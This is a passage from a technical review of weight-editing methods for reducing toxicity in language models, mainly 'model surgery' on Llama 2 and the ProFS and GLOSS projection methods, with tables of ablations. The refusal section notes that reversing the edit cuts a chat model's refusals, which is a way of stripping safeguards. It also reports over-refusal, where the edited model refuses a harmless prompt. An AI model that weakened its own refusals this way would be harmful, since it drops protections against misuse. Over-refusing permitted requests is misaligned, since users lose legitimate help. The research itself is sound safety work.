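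The sign of the up factor may not be random. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's up row with the vector the neuron writes, in 12 models including Llama 2 7B. A neuron with an open gate reinforces whatever its up row detects if the two vectors are similar, and reduces it if they are opposed. Reinforcing neurons are more common in the early and middle layers, and the share of reducing neurons grows in later layers. Forcing open the gate of an early or middle-layer neuron whose up row detects toxicity would therefore tend to add toxicity.

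This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the second quarter of the layers contributes most to the edit. Perhaps the up rows of the chosen neurons mostly detect something other than toxicity, or perhaps later layers turn the disturbance into a change in the right direction. The first possibility is harder to assess because Gerstner and Schütze also observe that in many neurons the gate row and the up row are nearly perpendicular yet seem to detect the same concept. The up row may well respond to toxic text even when it has little in common with the probe.

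The edit's overall effect is clearer than each neuron's contribution. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on the Jigsaw comments and applied the original probe to the new hidden states. The loss rose from 0.259 to 0.365 on toxic comments and fell from 0.243 to 0.214 on non-toxic ones. Both changes mean the states moved towards the non-toxic side. Using the same conversion as before, the probe's typical probability for the correct label on toxic comments fell from 77% to 69%.

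That is a modest shift for an edit that removes most of the toxic output on one benchmark. The probe still classifies most toxic comments as toxic, so the edited model has not lost its representation of toxicity. A modest shift may be enough, because making one alternative slightly more probable can stop a model from producing an insult. It is also possible that much of the effect runs along other directions, which this probe can't detect. Wang and colleagues say that they have not fully explored why the method works.

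### Toxicity and ability after the edit

The main test compares the edited Llama 2 7B with the unchanged model and six other methods of reducing toxicity, including LoRA fine-tuning, DPO and the task vector. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model, which should make it less toxic.

The remaining three methods intervene while the model runs. Contrastive decoding trains a few artificial prompt tokens that bring out toxic features, then subtracts those features during generation. Safe activation sets chosen MLP neurons to a fixed value so that they promote harmless words. Feature subtraction, from Lee and colleagues, subtracts a probe from the last layer's hidden state at every token.

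The toxicity columns in the table give the percentage of toxic continuations. The RealToxicityPrompts results cover only that dataset's hardest prompts. Average ability is the mean score on GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and TydiQA.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Average ability | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 | 10.5 |
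| DPO | 8.50 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Task vector | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6 | 73.5 | 35.6 | 6.16 |
| Safe activation | 38.9 | 71.9 | 34.2 | 6.84 |
| Feature subtraction | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Model surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |

Model surgery has the lowest toxicity on both benchmarks. It lowers average ability by one point and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. The ToxiGen result is more impressive, because avoiding swear words is not enough to do well on that benchmark and most of the other methods barely improve on the original model. However, the edited model still adds a toxic line to four in ten ToxiGen prompts.

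Feature subtraction also relies on a toxicity probe, and it is the only other method that has much effect on ToxiGen. However, it badly damages the model's abilities, lowering BBH from 39.0 to 15.7 and TydiQA from 48.1 to 21.3. Changing the gates uses the same kind of information with far less damage, presumably because the change depends on the text, whereas feature subtraction removes the same vector from every token. The model with feature subtraction also has the highest GSM8K score of all, at 15.5, so GSM8K is a poor guide to damage here.

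The edited model's continuations are more mixed than its scores suggest. After a list of insults about Native Americans, the unchanged model repeats one of them, while the edited model writes "native americans are the original people of the land", which is a real improvement. But after a list of hostile statements about Chinese people, the edited model writes that "we will be in china in 10 minutes" by car, and after one about trans people it writes a circular sentence with no content. A toxicity classifier counts all three as successes. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles and the four ability tests don't measure how often the model avoids an insult by writing nonsense, and no test checks whether it has become worse at ordinary, friendly writing about these groups.

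### How strong the baselines were

LoRA fine-tuning was meant to detoxify the model but made it more toxic on ToxiGen. Wang and colleagues blame the labels in the Jigsaw data. They trained the model to imitate comments labelled non-toxic, and some of these are plainly abusive. One calls other people idiots for undoing the writer's edits, and another jokes about a convicted sex offender.

The probe was trained on the same labels, but the labelling errors harmed it less than they harmed fine-tuning. A mislabelled comment pulls the probe's direction slightly the wrong way, and thousands of correctly labelled comments outweigh it. Fine-tuning on the same comment trains the model to produce its words. The probe therefore has the advantage that it can use data too noisy for fine-tuning. This does not count much against fine-tuning in general, because anyone who wanted a polite model would fine-tune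 it on cleaner text.

Label noise doesn't explain why fine-tuning harmed general ability so much, either. The average fell from 35.9 to 22.9, and it fell further, to 20.4, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model for a more positive tone on a different dataset. They chose the stopping point to balance behaviour and ability, and they show that training for longer improves behaviour but lowers ability. A likelier cause is that short comments are bad training material for a model that also has to reason and answer questions. Mixing in some general text, a common precaution, might have prevented much of the loss.

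The task vector was an attempt to get round the noise in the labels. It needs only the toxic comments, where mislabelling seems to be less of a problem. It did better than LoRA in every column but still lost over four points of average ability.

DPO, the most important baseline, comes close to model surgery on RealToxicityPrompts, with 8.50% against model surgery's 5.17%, but is far behind on ToxiGen, with 68.7% against 39.9%. It preserves slightly more average ability than model surgery but has slightly higher perplexity. For this baseline, Wang and colleagues cite *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), in which Li, Yong and Bach trained on the pairs that Lee and colleagues had built for GPT-2.

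The probe-driven toxic text in the DPO pairs probably resembles the crude continuations of RealToxicityPrompts far more than ToxiGen's polite-sounding prejudice. The Jigsaw comments used to train the probe come from people arguing and should cover more kinds of hostility. The gap on ToxiGen may therefore reflect the data at least as much as the method. A fair test would train DPO on pairs drawn from the same comments as the probe. So far, the table supports only the conclusion that the edit reduces crude toxicity as well as a reasonable DPO run does, without any preference pairs.

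A later paper, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025), appears to provide a second test. For its own method, it reports toxicity of 32.1% on ToxiGen, lower than with model surgery, and 5.90% on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly higher. Damirchi and colleagues compared the toxic task vector with the weight changes of seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, trained on material such as physics books. They removed whatever it had in common with the others and subtracted only the remainder, which kept average ability between 34.2 and 34.7.

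Damirchi and colleagues copied the figures for model surgery from the original table, so their work doesn't replicate the edit. The comparison also favours their method, because they made a separate toxic vector for each benchmark by fine-tuning on that benchmark's dataset. The model surgery probe was trained on neither dataset, and a single edited model was tested on both benchmarks. Their result still shows that a method based on fine-tuning can reach similar toxicity scores without the collapse seen in the LoRA baseline.

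### Time and memory

Training the probe takes almost all the compute in model surgery. It requires running the model on the labelled texts, but not computing gradients through the model. For some behaviours a few hundred texts were enough. The edit takes far less compute. Calculating the cosine similarity between the probe and all 352,256 gate rows takes about three billion multiplications, fewer than the model performs to process one token.

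The reported times are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues list 0.5 hours for the edit and 6.9 hours for fine-tuning, which is nearly 14 times as long, but they say in the text that the edit is 4.8 times faster, which would put fine-tuning at 2.4 hours. Either one figure is wrong or the text and the table use different baselines. Li, Yong and Bach's DPO run on Llama 2 took around 24 hours on older graphics cards. The edit is faster by all of these figures, but none includes the time spent trying values of $\alpha$ and testing the results.

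How much memory model surgery saves depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning it is compared with. Llama 2 7B's weights take up about 13.5 GB at two bytes each, and model surgery needs little more than that. Fine-tuning all the weights in the usual way also requires storage for gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which brings the total to roughly 108 GB, not counting the activations stored during training.

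LoRA avoids most of this, because only the small added matrices need gradients. Li, Yong and Bach used QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights to about four bits each, so they fit in about 3.4 GB. Training needs more memory than that, but the total may not be much higher than what model surgery requires on an uncompressed model. The edit's clearer advantages over this kind of fine-tuning are that it is faster and needs labelled texts instead of pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

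## Which parts of the Llama 2 edit do the work, and how far it carries

Model surgery adds a chosen direction to a chosen set of gate rows. Wang and colleagues tested each choice by replacing it with a random one and leaving the rest of the edit unchanged. The direction clearly matters, while the choice of rows matters a great deal on one toxicity benchmark and fairly little on the other.

### Random directions and random rows

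| Edit to Llama 2 7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Average ability | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Probe added to the chosen rows | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| Random direction added to the chosen rows | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 | 6.29 |
| Probe added to random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 | 6.43 |
| Probe subtracted from the most aligned rows | 34.8 | 79.9 | 35.1 | 6.26 |

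The random direction, a vector of Gaussian noise, achieved 22% of the full edit's reduction on RealToxicityPrompts and 6% on ToxiGen. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the noise disturbed the model less, raising perplexity by 0.19 compared with 0.43 for the probe. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the probe's direction must account for much of the effect.

Adding the real probe to random rows achieved 79% of the full reduction on RealToxicityPrompts but only 12% on ToxiGen. Choosing the rows therefore mattered much more on ToxiGen, and testing only on RealToxicityPrompts would have made it seem almost unnecessary.

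The formula for the gated MLP suggests why the two choices might have different effects. For a small edit strength, adding the probe $w_1$ to a set $S$ of gate rows changes the block's output by about

$$\Delta(x)\approx\alpha\,(w_1\cdot x)\sum_{i\in S}\text{SiLU}'(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,d_i ,$$

where $\text{SiLU}'$ is the slope of the SiLU function. The factor in front of the sum depends on the direction, and it sets how strongly the edit acts on a given text. The sum depends on the rows, and it sets what the edited neurons write. With random rows, the edit still acts most strongly on text that is far along the probe, but what it writes there is a more or less arbitrary mixture.

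An arbitrary push may be enough to prevent a swear word, because the model only has to pick a different word. Hostile output is harder to avoid on ToxiGen prompts. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe the hostility in these prompts as almost all implicit, so the model has to change what it claims, not just its vocabulary. This explanation is a guess. Wang and colleagues say only that activating random neurons may do less to move the output away from the unwanted region.

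Subtracting the probe from the rows most aligned with it, which switches off neurons that respond to toxic text, did worse on both benchmarks than adding it to random rows. One possible reason is that SiLU is bounded below but not above. Adding 6 to a gate input of −1 raises the output by 5.2, while subtracting 6 from an input of 1 lowers it by only 0.8. Perplexity also rose less, which suggests that the subtraction disturbed the model less.

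### Layers, and how strong the edit has to be

Another possible explanation for the result with random rows is that the edit was weaker. The experiments on layers support this. Wang and colleagues repeated the edit four times, leaving out a different quarter of Llama 2's 32 layers each time.

| Layers left out | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Average ability | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
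| None | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| 1–8 | 6.18 | 41.5 | 34.6 | 6.45 |
| 9–16 | 23.1 | 76.4 | 36.2 | 6.21 |
| 17–24 | 18.9 | 66.6 | 34.4 | 6.23 |
| 25–32 | 9.26 | 50.7 | 35.3 | 6.43 |

Leaving out layers 9–16 loses 93% of the effect on ToxiGen but only 39% of the effect on RealToxicityPrompts. Leaving out layers 17–24 loses 68% and 30%, respectively. The two ToxiGen losses add up to 161%, so the layers' contributions are not additive. The edit seems to affect ToxiGen results only once it is strong enough, which takes both middle quarters of the layers.

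Like edits to random rows, these edits to properly chosen rows had a large effect on RealToxicityPrompts and a small one on ToxiGen. This pattern is therefore weak evidence that the chosen rows have a special connection to implicit hostility.

Sample outputs at different edit strengths also suggest a threshold. One prompt, about a feminist berating a man in public, got the same continuation at every strength from −3 to 0.5, but a different one at 0.7. The continuations of several other prompts kept their insults or swear words up to 0.5 and lost most of them at 0.7.

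A higher edit strength on random rows might then have reduced ToxiGen toxicity too, though possibly with a greater loss of ability. Wang and colleagues don't report this test, or one that varies the number of rows. Drawing the random rows from the same layers as the chosen ones would also help, as Chen and colleagues did with their safety neurons. If the chosen rows cluster in the middle layers, drawing random rows from the whole network would put fewer changes in the layers where they have the most effect.

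Such a comparison can depend heavily on the edit, as Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B, a version of the first Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, for truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made answers more truthful, while doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the selected one. They then sampled 24 single heads at random and found five at which a trained edit was as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

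By analogy, model surgery's row selection could be useful even if it doesn't locate the source of Llama 2's toxicity. It may find rows that suit one particular formula. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that a successful edit to a component does not show that the component was necessary or the best place to edit. This may not matter to someone who just wants a less toxic model, since model surgery avoids the gradient descent that the trained edits require. It matters more to someone who wants to use the edit as evidence about how the model works.

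Wang and colleagues also varied the layer that supplies the probe. Probes from layers 16 and 31 reduced toxicity about as much as the standard one from layer 32. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell to 4.59% with the layer 16 probe and 5.09% with the layer 31 probe, and on ToxiGen it fell to about 41% with either. But the layer 16 probe lowered MMLU from 41.7 to 37.4, while the standard probe left it unchanged, and the layer 31 probe raised perplexity to 7.26. A probe from layer 1 was worse on every measure, leaving toxicity at 31.2% on RealToxicityPrompts and 74.5% on ToxiGen and lowering average ability to 28.8. The hidden state that early in the network probably still reflects the individual words more than the tone of the passage.

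The ability scores are noisy, so small differences between them mean little. When the edit skipped layers 9–16, the edited model scored 0.3 points higher than the unchanged one, though there is no obvious reason the edit would improve its reasoning.

### Editing other matrices

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to each of the other matrices in Llama 2's layers. They report only RealToxicityPrompts scores and perplexity for this comparison.

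| Matrix edited | RealToxicityPrompts | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 5.17 | 6.53 |
| Down | 26.02 | 7.09 |
| Value | 30.03 | 7.75 |
| Up | 38.28 | 6.78 |
| Key | 42.20 | 6.47 |
| Query | 45.12 | 7.78 |
| Attention output | 52.46 | 6.52 |

The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it receives from them. Editing the gate suppresses the unwanted behaviour far more than editing any of the other matrices. Only the key and attention output edits give lower perplexity, and the difference is trivial.

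The up-matrix result makes sense given the formula. A larger up factor has little effect when the gate is closed, and choosing up rows by their similarity to the probe doesn't ensure that their gates are open.

The test is less fair to the down and attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream. Adding a toxicity direction to what a neuron writes should make the output more toxic whenever the neuron's activation is positive, so the direction would normally be subtracted or projected out. The attention output matrix has 4,096 entries in both its rows and its columns, but only the columns lie in the space where the probe was found. If the probe was added to the rows, the edit amounted to adding an arbitrary vector, which might explain why it didn't reduce toxicity at all. The comparison shows that this method works best on gates, but other methods could still work well on the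 down and attention output matrices.

### Refusal and tone

The same method works on other behaviours, though the effect is smaller. For refusal, Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B Chat, the version Meta trained to hold conversations and decline harmful requests. They trained the probe on 500 responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's refusals. Some responses complied and others refused.

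The edited model refused 77.4% of jailbreak prompts on a separate benchmark, up from 64.6%, which means it stopped about a third of the attacks that had previously worked. Refusals rose in all five categories of harm, but misinformation remained a weak point, with refusals rising from 39.6% to only 54.9%. The average ability score fell from 38.5 to 37.5, and perplexity rose from 7.98 to 8.10. Editing the weights in the opposite direction cut refusals to 49.5%, so the method can also weaken safeguards.

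The edit can raise the refusal rate without preventing any harm. In one of the printed examples, a convoluted prompt asks for a dialogue that includes a biased lesson plan. The original model rambles harmlessly about time machines and transcending the ego, while the edited model refuses. The ability tests don't detect over-refusal.

For tone, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on texts labelled by emotion. They had the edited model continue gloomy messages and used ChatGPT to judge whether the continuations were still negative. The share that was neutral or positive rose from 36.4% to 54.8%, while the average ability score fell from 35.9 to 34.0. The task vector did nearly as well, with 52.0% and an ability score of 33.5. LoRA fine-tuning reached 56.8% but badly damaged the model, raising perplexity to 18.71. Model surgery's lead over the task vector was much smaller here than on toxicity.

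A more positive reply is also not necessarily a better one. When someone writes that they feel like a loser and hate being where they are, the edited model adds "and i love you". Its continuation for someone who feels selfish, about thinking of ways to improve, is more sensible.

### Other models

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Average ability | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
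| CodeLlama 7B | 48.2 → 10.9 | 83.5 → 43.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 | 7.51 → 8.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 7.67 | 83.1 → 32.5 | 53.7 → 53.2 | 5.83 → 6.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.5 → 11.8 | 84.2 → 67.7 | 59.8 → 58.6 | 3.68 → 4.04 |

Mistral 7B provides the best evidence that the edit can leave general ability intact. It solves 42.8% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems before the edit and 42.5% after, and unlike Llama 2 7B, it had plenty of room to get worse. It also has the largest fall in toxicity on ToxiGen. CodeLlama's similar result is less surprising because it is a version of Llama 2 trained further on code.

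In Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, toxicity fell by almost three quarters on RealToxicityPrompts but only by a fifth on ToxiGen. Editing random rows or leaving out layers produced the same imbalance in the 7B model, so the edit may have been too weak for the larger one. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP neurons each, about 2.3 million in all. Wang and colleagues list settings only for 7B models. If they again edited 16,384 rows, they changed 0.7% of the neurons instead of 4.7%. Alternatively, a larger model may represent implicit hostility in more varied ways than one direction can capture. Editing more rows would help distinguish the two explanations.

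These models all date from 2023, so the results don't show how the edit would affect current models, which often reason at length before they answer.

### Why other abilities mostly survive

Wang and colleagues attribute the preserved abilities to the near-right angle between the probe and the average hidden states of ordinary tasks, with cosine similarities of at most 0.07. But if half of a prompt's tokens have a cosine similarity of +0.3 to the probe and the other half −0.3, the similarity of their average hidden state may be close to zero even though the edit alters the gates at every token. The comparison also leaves out the average hidden state of toxic text, so one can't tell whether 0.07 is a tenth of the value for toxic text or half of it.

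The refusal and tone edits are another test of whether overlap with the probe causes the damage. Each table cell gives the cosine similarity between the probe and the task's average hidden state, then the change in score.

| Edit | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 0.02, −0.2 | 0.07, −1.3 | 0.07, −2.5 |
| More refusals | 0.00, −1.6 | 0.01, +1.6 | 0.03, −3.4 |
| More positive | 0.01, −2.0 | 0.07, −2.4 | 0.05, −0.8 |

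Under the toxicity edit, tasks with more overlap lost more, but the other two edits mostly don't follow this pattern. The largest loss, on TydiQA after the refusal edit, occurred with a similarity of only 0.03. Editing along the random direction, which should be nearly perpendicular to everything, still lowered average ability by 0.8 points, almost as much as editing along the toxicity probe.

A simpler explanation is that changing under 5% of the gate rows by this amount usually does little harm, whatever the direction. The exception is the layer 1 probe, which lowered the score by seven points, and its direction may well have overlapped with ordinary text. Perhaps a perpendicular direction prevents severe damage to the model without predicting the small losses.

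Wang and colleagues' plots of neuron activity on toxic and GSM8K prompts confirm that the edit is selective in the rows it changes. But the plots cover only those rows, and they count activations without showing their strength. They also leave out BBH and TydiQA.

Other neurons could change as well, because the edit changes the input to later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows such an indirect effect with two perpendicular directions that both control refusal. Removing either one from the hidden states also weakened the other in later layers. So a direction can be perpendicular to what a task needs at one layer and still affect the task in later layers.

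### Two edits in one model

Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic, then trained a probe for negative tone on the edited model and used it for a second edit that made the output more negative in tone. This is a reasonable test of whether the two behaviours can be separated, since abusive text is usually negative too.

The second edit raised the share of negative continuations from 65.3% to 74.2%. It didn't undo the first edit, since toxicity stayed close to its earlier values, at 5.42% on RealToxicityPrompts and 37.4% on ToxiGen. Average ability fell from 34.9 to 33.2, and perplexity rose from 6.53 to 7.14. Compared with the original model, the two edits together lowered ability by 2.7 points and raised perplexity by about one point. The negativity edit on its own had lowered ability by 3.5 points and raised perplexity to 6.91. The losses seem to accumulate, though no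 faster than one would expect from the two edits separately.

Two edits to one model are limited evidence, and Llama 2 7B may be unusually easy to edit. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied edits for ten attacks, one after another, to each of six models. It used DINM, a method that updates weights in a region where safe and unsafe inputs produce different internal activity. Only Llama 2 7B improved steadily. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became much more repetitive, and in Ministral 8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased. DINM trains on individual attacks, so model surgery may not fail in the same ways, but these results are a reason to test more than two edits on more than one model.

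### Low toxicity scores and meaningless text

Toxicity classifiers don't flag meaningless text, so an edit can seem to work when it has made the model produce nonsense. Dong and colleagues found that a strong DINM edit nearly eliminated unsafe answers to 50 attacks, but three of the models produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "car" over and over. They call this pseudo-detoxification. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition, so the researchers counted both as failures when choosing their settings.

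Llama 2's ability scores and perplexity after model surgery rule out a general collapse of this kind, and many of the printed continuations are fine. For example, after a profane outburst from a man called Bob, the unchanged model continues with more insults, while the model edited at strength 1.0 writes "We're not going to get a second chance to do this".

Milder problems are common among the published examples, though. The seven ToxiGen continuations that Wang and colleagues print include the nonsense about driving to China, the circular sentence about trans people, and one about Mexicans that makes a decent point and then repeats it almost word for word. Another correctly states that the Middle East is a region and not a country, but hardly engages with the prompt. On a profane prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, the model with an edit strength of 1.0 writes "the doing. I want to talk about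 the doing." The unedited model only repeated one swear word, so its output was barely coherent to begin with. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often the edited model writes nonsense. The RealToxicityPrompts examples also stop at a strength of 1.0, slightly below the 1.08 used for the main results.

The more selective the edit, the less this damage will show up in WikiText perplexity or the ability tests, so one would have to look for it in the continuations of toxic prompts.

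Newer studies include checks of this kind. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses a second language model to rate each generated sentence as incoherent, awkward or fluent, on the grounds that perplexity can miss the difference. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studies true-or-false questions, interprets an intervention's effect only if the model still gives one of the two valid answers. An equivalent check for model surgery would count a continuation as a success only if it is both non-toxic and coherent. The edit's 5.17% on RealToxicityPrompts could then look less impressive, but so could the scores of the other methods tested, several of which raised perplexity more.

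## Removing toxic directions from the matrices that write them

Model surgery changes what a few neurons respond to, but an editor can instead change what neurons write. Disabling the most toxic neurons reduces toxicity only slightly. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe, and the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. One reason is that a neuron whose vector points away from toxicity still promotes swear words when its activation is negative.

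A projection removes the toxic direction from every output vector in a layer, so there is no need to choose neurons. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) built such an edit, ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. It needs no probe, gradient or edit strength.

### From paired texts to a filter

ProFS starts from pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. Uppaal and colleagues took 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for DPO, ran them through the model, and recorded one vector per text at each layer. The differences $t_i = x_i^{\text{tox}}-x_i^{\text{non}}$, one for each pair $i$, form the rows of a matrix $T_0$.

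The next step protects the model's grammar. The average vector of the non-toxic texts, $\mu$, points towards commas, "the", "and" and other very common tokens. Texts vary in how much of $\mu$ they contain, so some of it remains in the differences. ProFS removes that part from every row, a step called centring:

$$T = T_0\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\|\mu\|^2}\right).$$

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the pairs differ most. The first, $v_1$, is the unit vector that maximises $\sum_i (t_i\cdot v)^2$, where $t_i$ is now the $i$-th centred row. Each later direction maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two directions promote swear words and insults. The third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth promotes "globalization" and "continent", so removing too many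 directions begins to remove ordinary topics. Uppaal and colleagues kept two directions for GPT-2 and ten for each larger model, choosing the number with a statistical estimate and then cross-validation.

The edit itself is one matrix product per layer:

$$P=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^{\top},\qquad W' = (I-P)\,W ,$$

where $W$ is the MLP's output matrix and $k$ is the number of directions. Each layer has its own $P$. The main GPT-2 results come from editing layers 15 to 24, the last ten.

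Take a hidden state with two entries and a toxic direction $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Then

$$I-vv^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Neuron's output vector | Amount along v | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | (−4, 3) |
| (0, −5) | −4 | (2.4, −1.8) |

If the first two neurons are active with strength 1, the unedited block writes 3 units of toxicity and the edited block writes none. If all three are active at that strength, the unedited block writes −1, which makes the hidden state less toxic, and the edit removes that effect too. ProFS therefore stops the MLPs from writing in either direction along the toxicity axis, rather than pushing the model towards the less toxic end.

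### Why flipped labels hardly matter

The case for ProFS rests on a factor model, which treats each text's vector as a sum of a few parts:

$$x^{\text{tox}}_i=a_i\mu+Bf_i+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u_i,\qquad x^{\text{non}}_i=a'_i\mu+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u'_i .$$

The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ gives the amount of each in text $i$. The term $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ is the context that both texts share, and $u_i$ and $u'_i$ are noise. Subtraction cancels the context and centring removes $\mu$, leaving toxicity plus noise.

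Real pairs fit this only loosely, because the two texts share an opening and then diverge. In one pair about netball associations, the ordinary text goes on to describe an investigation after a scandal, while the other reports that a world tournament has been cancelled and contains nothing very toxic. Such mismatches may explain why topics appear among the lower-ranked directions.

Swapping the labels of a pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$. The singular vectors depend only on

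$$T^{\top}T=\sum_i t_i t_i^{\top},$$

where the two minus signs cancel. With differences of (3, 1) and (2, 0), for example, this matrix has rows (13, 3) and (3, 1) whichever way round each pair is. The difference of means has no such protection. It is (2.5, 0.5) with correct labels and (0.5, 0.5) if the second pair is the wrong way round.

Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 500 pairs. The table gives toxicity scores (in per cent) from Detoxify, the classifier that Yang and colleagues also used.

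| Pairs with flipped labels | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

The unedited model scores 48.0, so DPO has lost all its benefit once half the labels are wrong. The slight rise for ProFS probably comes from centring. Flipped labels put toxic texts into the set used to compute $\mu$, which the proof treats as fixed. The effect is small because the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction.

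This robustness covers only swapped labels. A pair in which neither text is toxic, or both are, has no correct order and just adds noise. The result also means that ProFS doesn't identify which end of the axis is toxic, so swapping every label would produce practically the same edited model.

Removing both ends of the direction is acceptable for toxicity, because people want text with no toxic component. Uppaal and colleagues also edited Mistral 7B using 500 pairs from a general dataset of better and worse answers. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. This result is more puzzling, because swapping the better and worse answers in every pair should produce an edited model whose answers are preferred just as often. Perhaps the edit removes some variation that GPT-4o mini dislikes at both ends.

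The printed answers are inconclusive. When asked how to steal colleagues' banking passwords with a fake website, the edited model generated the answer "you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught". The judge preferred this to the original model's answer, a muddled explanation of why encryption makes the theft impossible.

### Toxicity and ability with 500 pairs

In the main comparison, ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Ability is the average score on seven tests of reading comprehension, science and common sense.

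| Model | Toxicity: unchanged / DPO / ProFS | Perplexity: unchanged / DPO / ProFS | Ability: unchanged / DPO / ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.2 / 64.6 / 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for chat | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.6 / 63.7 / 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.6 / 51.6 / 51.8 |
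| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.9 / 52.5 / 52.5 |

The edited Mistral averages here are calculated from its seven individual scores and differ slightly from the published averages of 65.3 for DPO and 63.6 for ProFS.

ProFS reduces toxicity more than this DPO baseline in four of the five models, with slightly higher perplexity in most of them. The gain is much smaller outside GPT-2, and only three points in OPT. Ability barely changes, although Mistral loses two to three points on three of the seven tests.

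However, the DPO baseline was weak. It cut GPT-2's toxicity by a quarter, compared with 44% for ProFS. Lee and colleagues' DPO run on all 24,576 pairs cut toxicity by more than half, as did Yang and colleagues' run when scored by Detoxify. These studies differ in how they generate and score text, but they suggest that ProFS's advantage is that it needs little data, and that a full DPO run can reduce toxicity more.

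With 5 pairs, ProFS already lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 40.7, and with 50 to 30.6. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 gained only 0.2 points. The factor model predicts roughly this. With one toxic direction and random noise, the error in the estimated subspace is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ the length of the hidden state. For GPT-2's 1,024 entries, the sum falls from 0.48 at 5 pairs to 0.17 at 50 and 0.08 at 500. Beyond that, more pairs have little error left to remove.

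Omitting centring was one of two variations that did serious harm. GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 9.9, the lowest of any run, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense such as "The quick brown fox urchin (Phacronictes alb". The model still swore after the prompt "Holy", which the centred model continues with "School of Medicine". Its low toxicity score partly reflects the loss of meaningful text, as with Dong and colleagues' repetitive models.

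Editing the wrong layers can also increase toxicity. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised it from 48.0 to 74.6. Editing all 24 layers gave a toxicity of 49.8 and a perplexity of 46.3, even though the 24 include the ten layers that give the best result when only those ten are edited.

### One subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues attribute part of this problem to noise. They used 500 pairs to find the top direction in each layer of a small Qwen3 model. This direction promotes swear words in layers 21 and 22, but it promotes word fragments such as "municip" in layer 12 and the words "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in layer 27. A filter built from layers 12 and 27 would remove something other than toxicity.

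The GLOSS method collects candidate directions from every layer and projects each onto the vocabulary. It keeps the directions whose top-ranked tokens most often appear on a list of bad words and condenses them into a single subspace of 5 to 14 directions. It then projects this subspace out of every MLP output matrix from an early or middle layer onwards.

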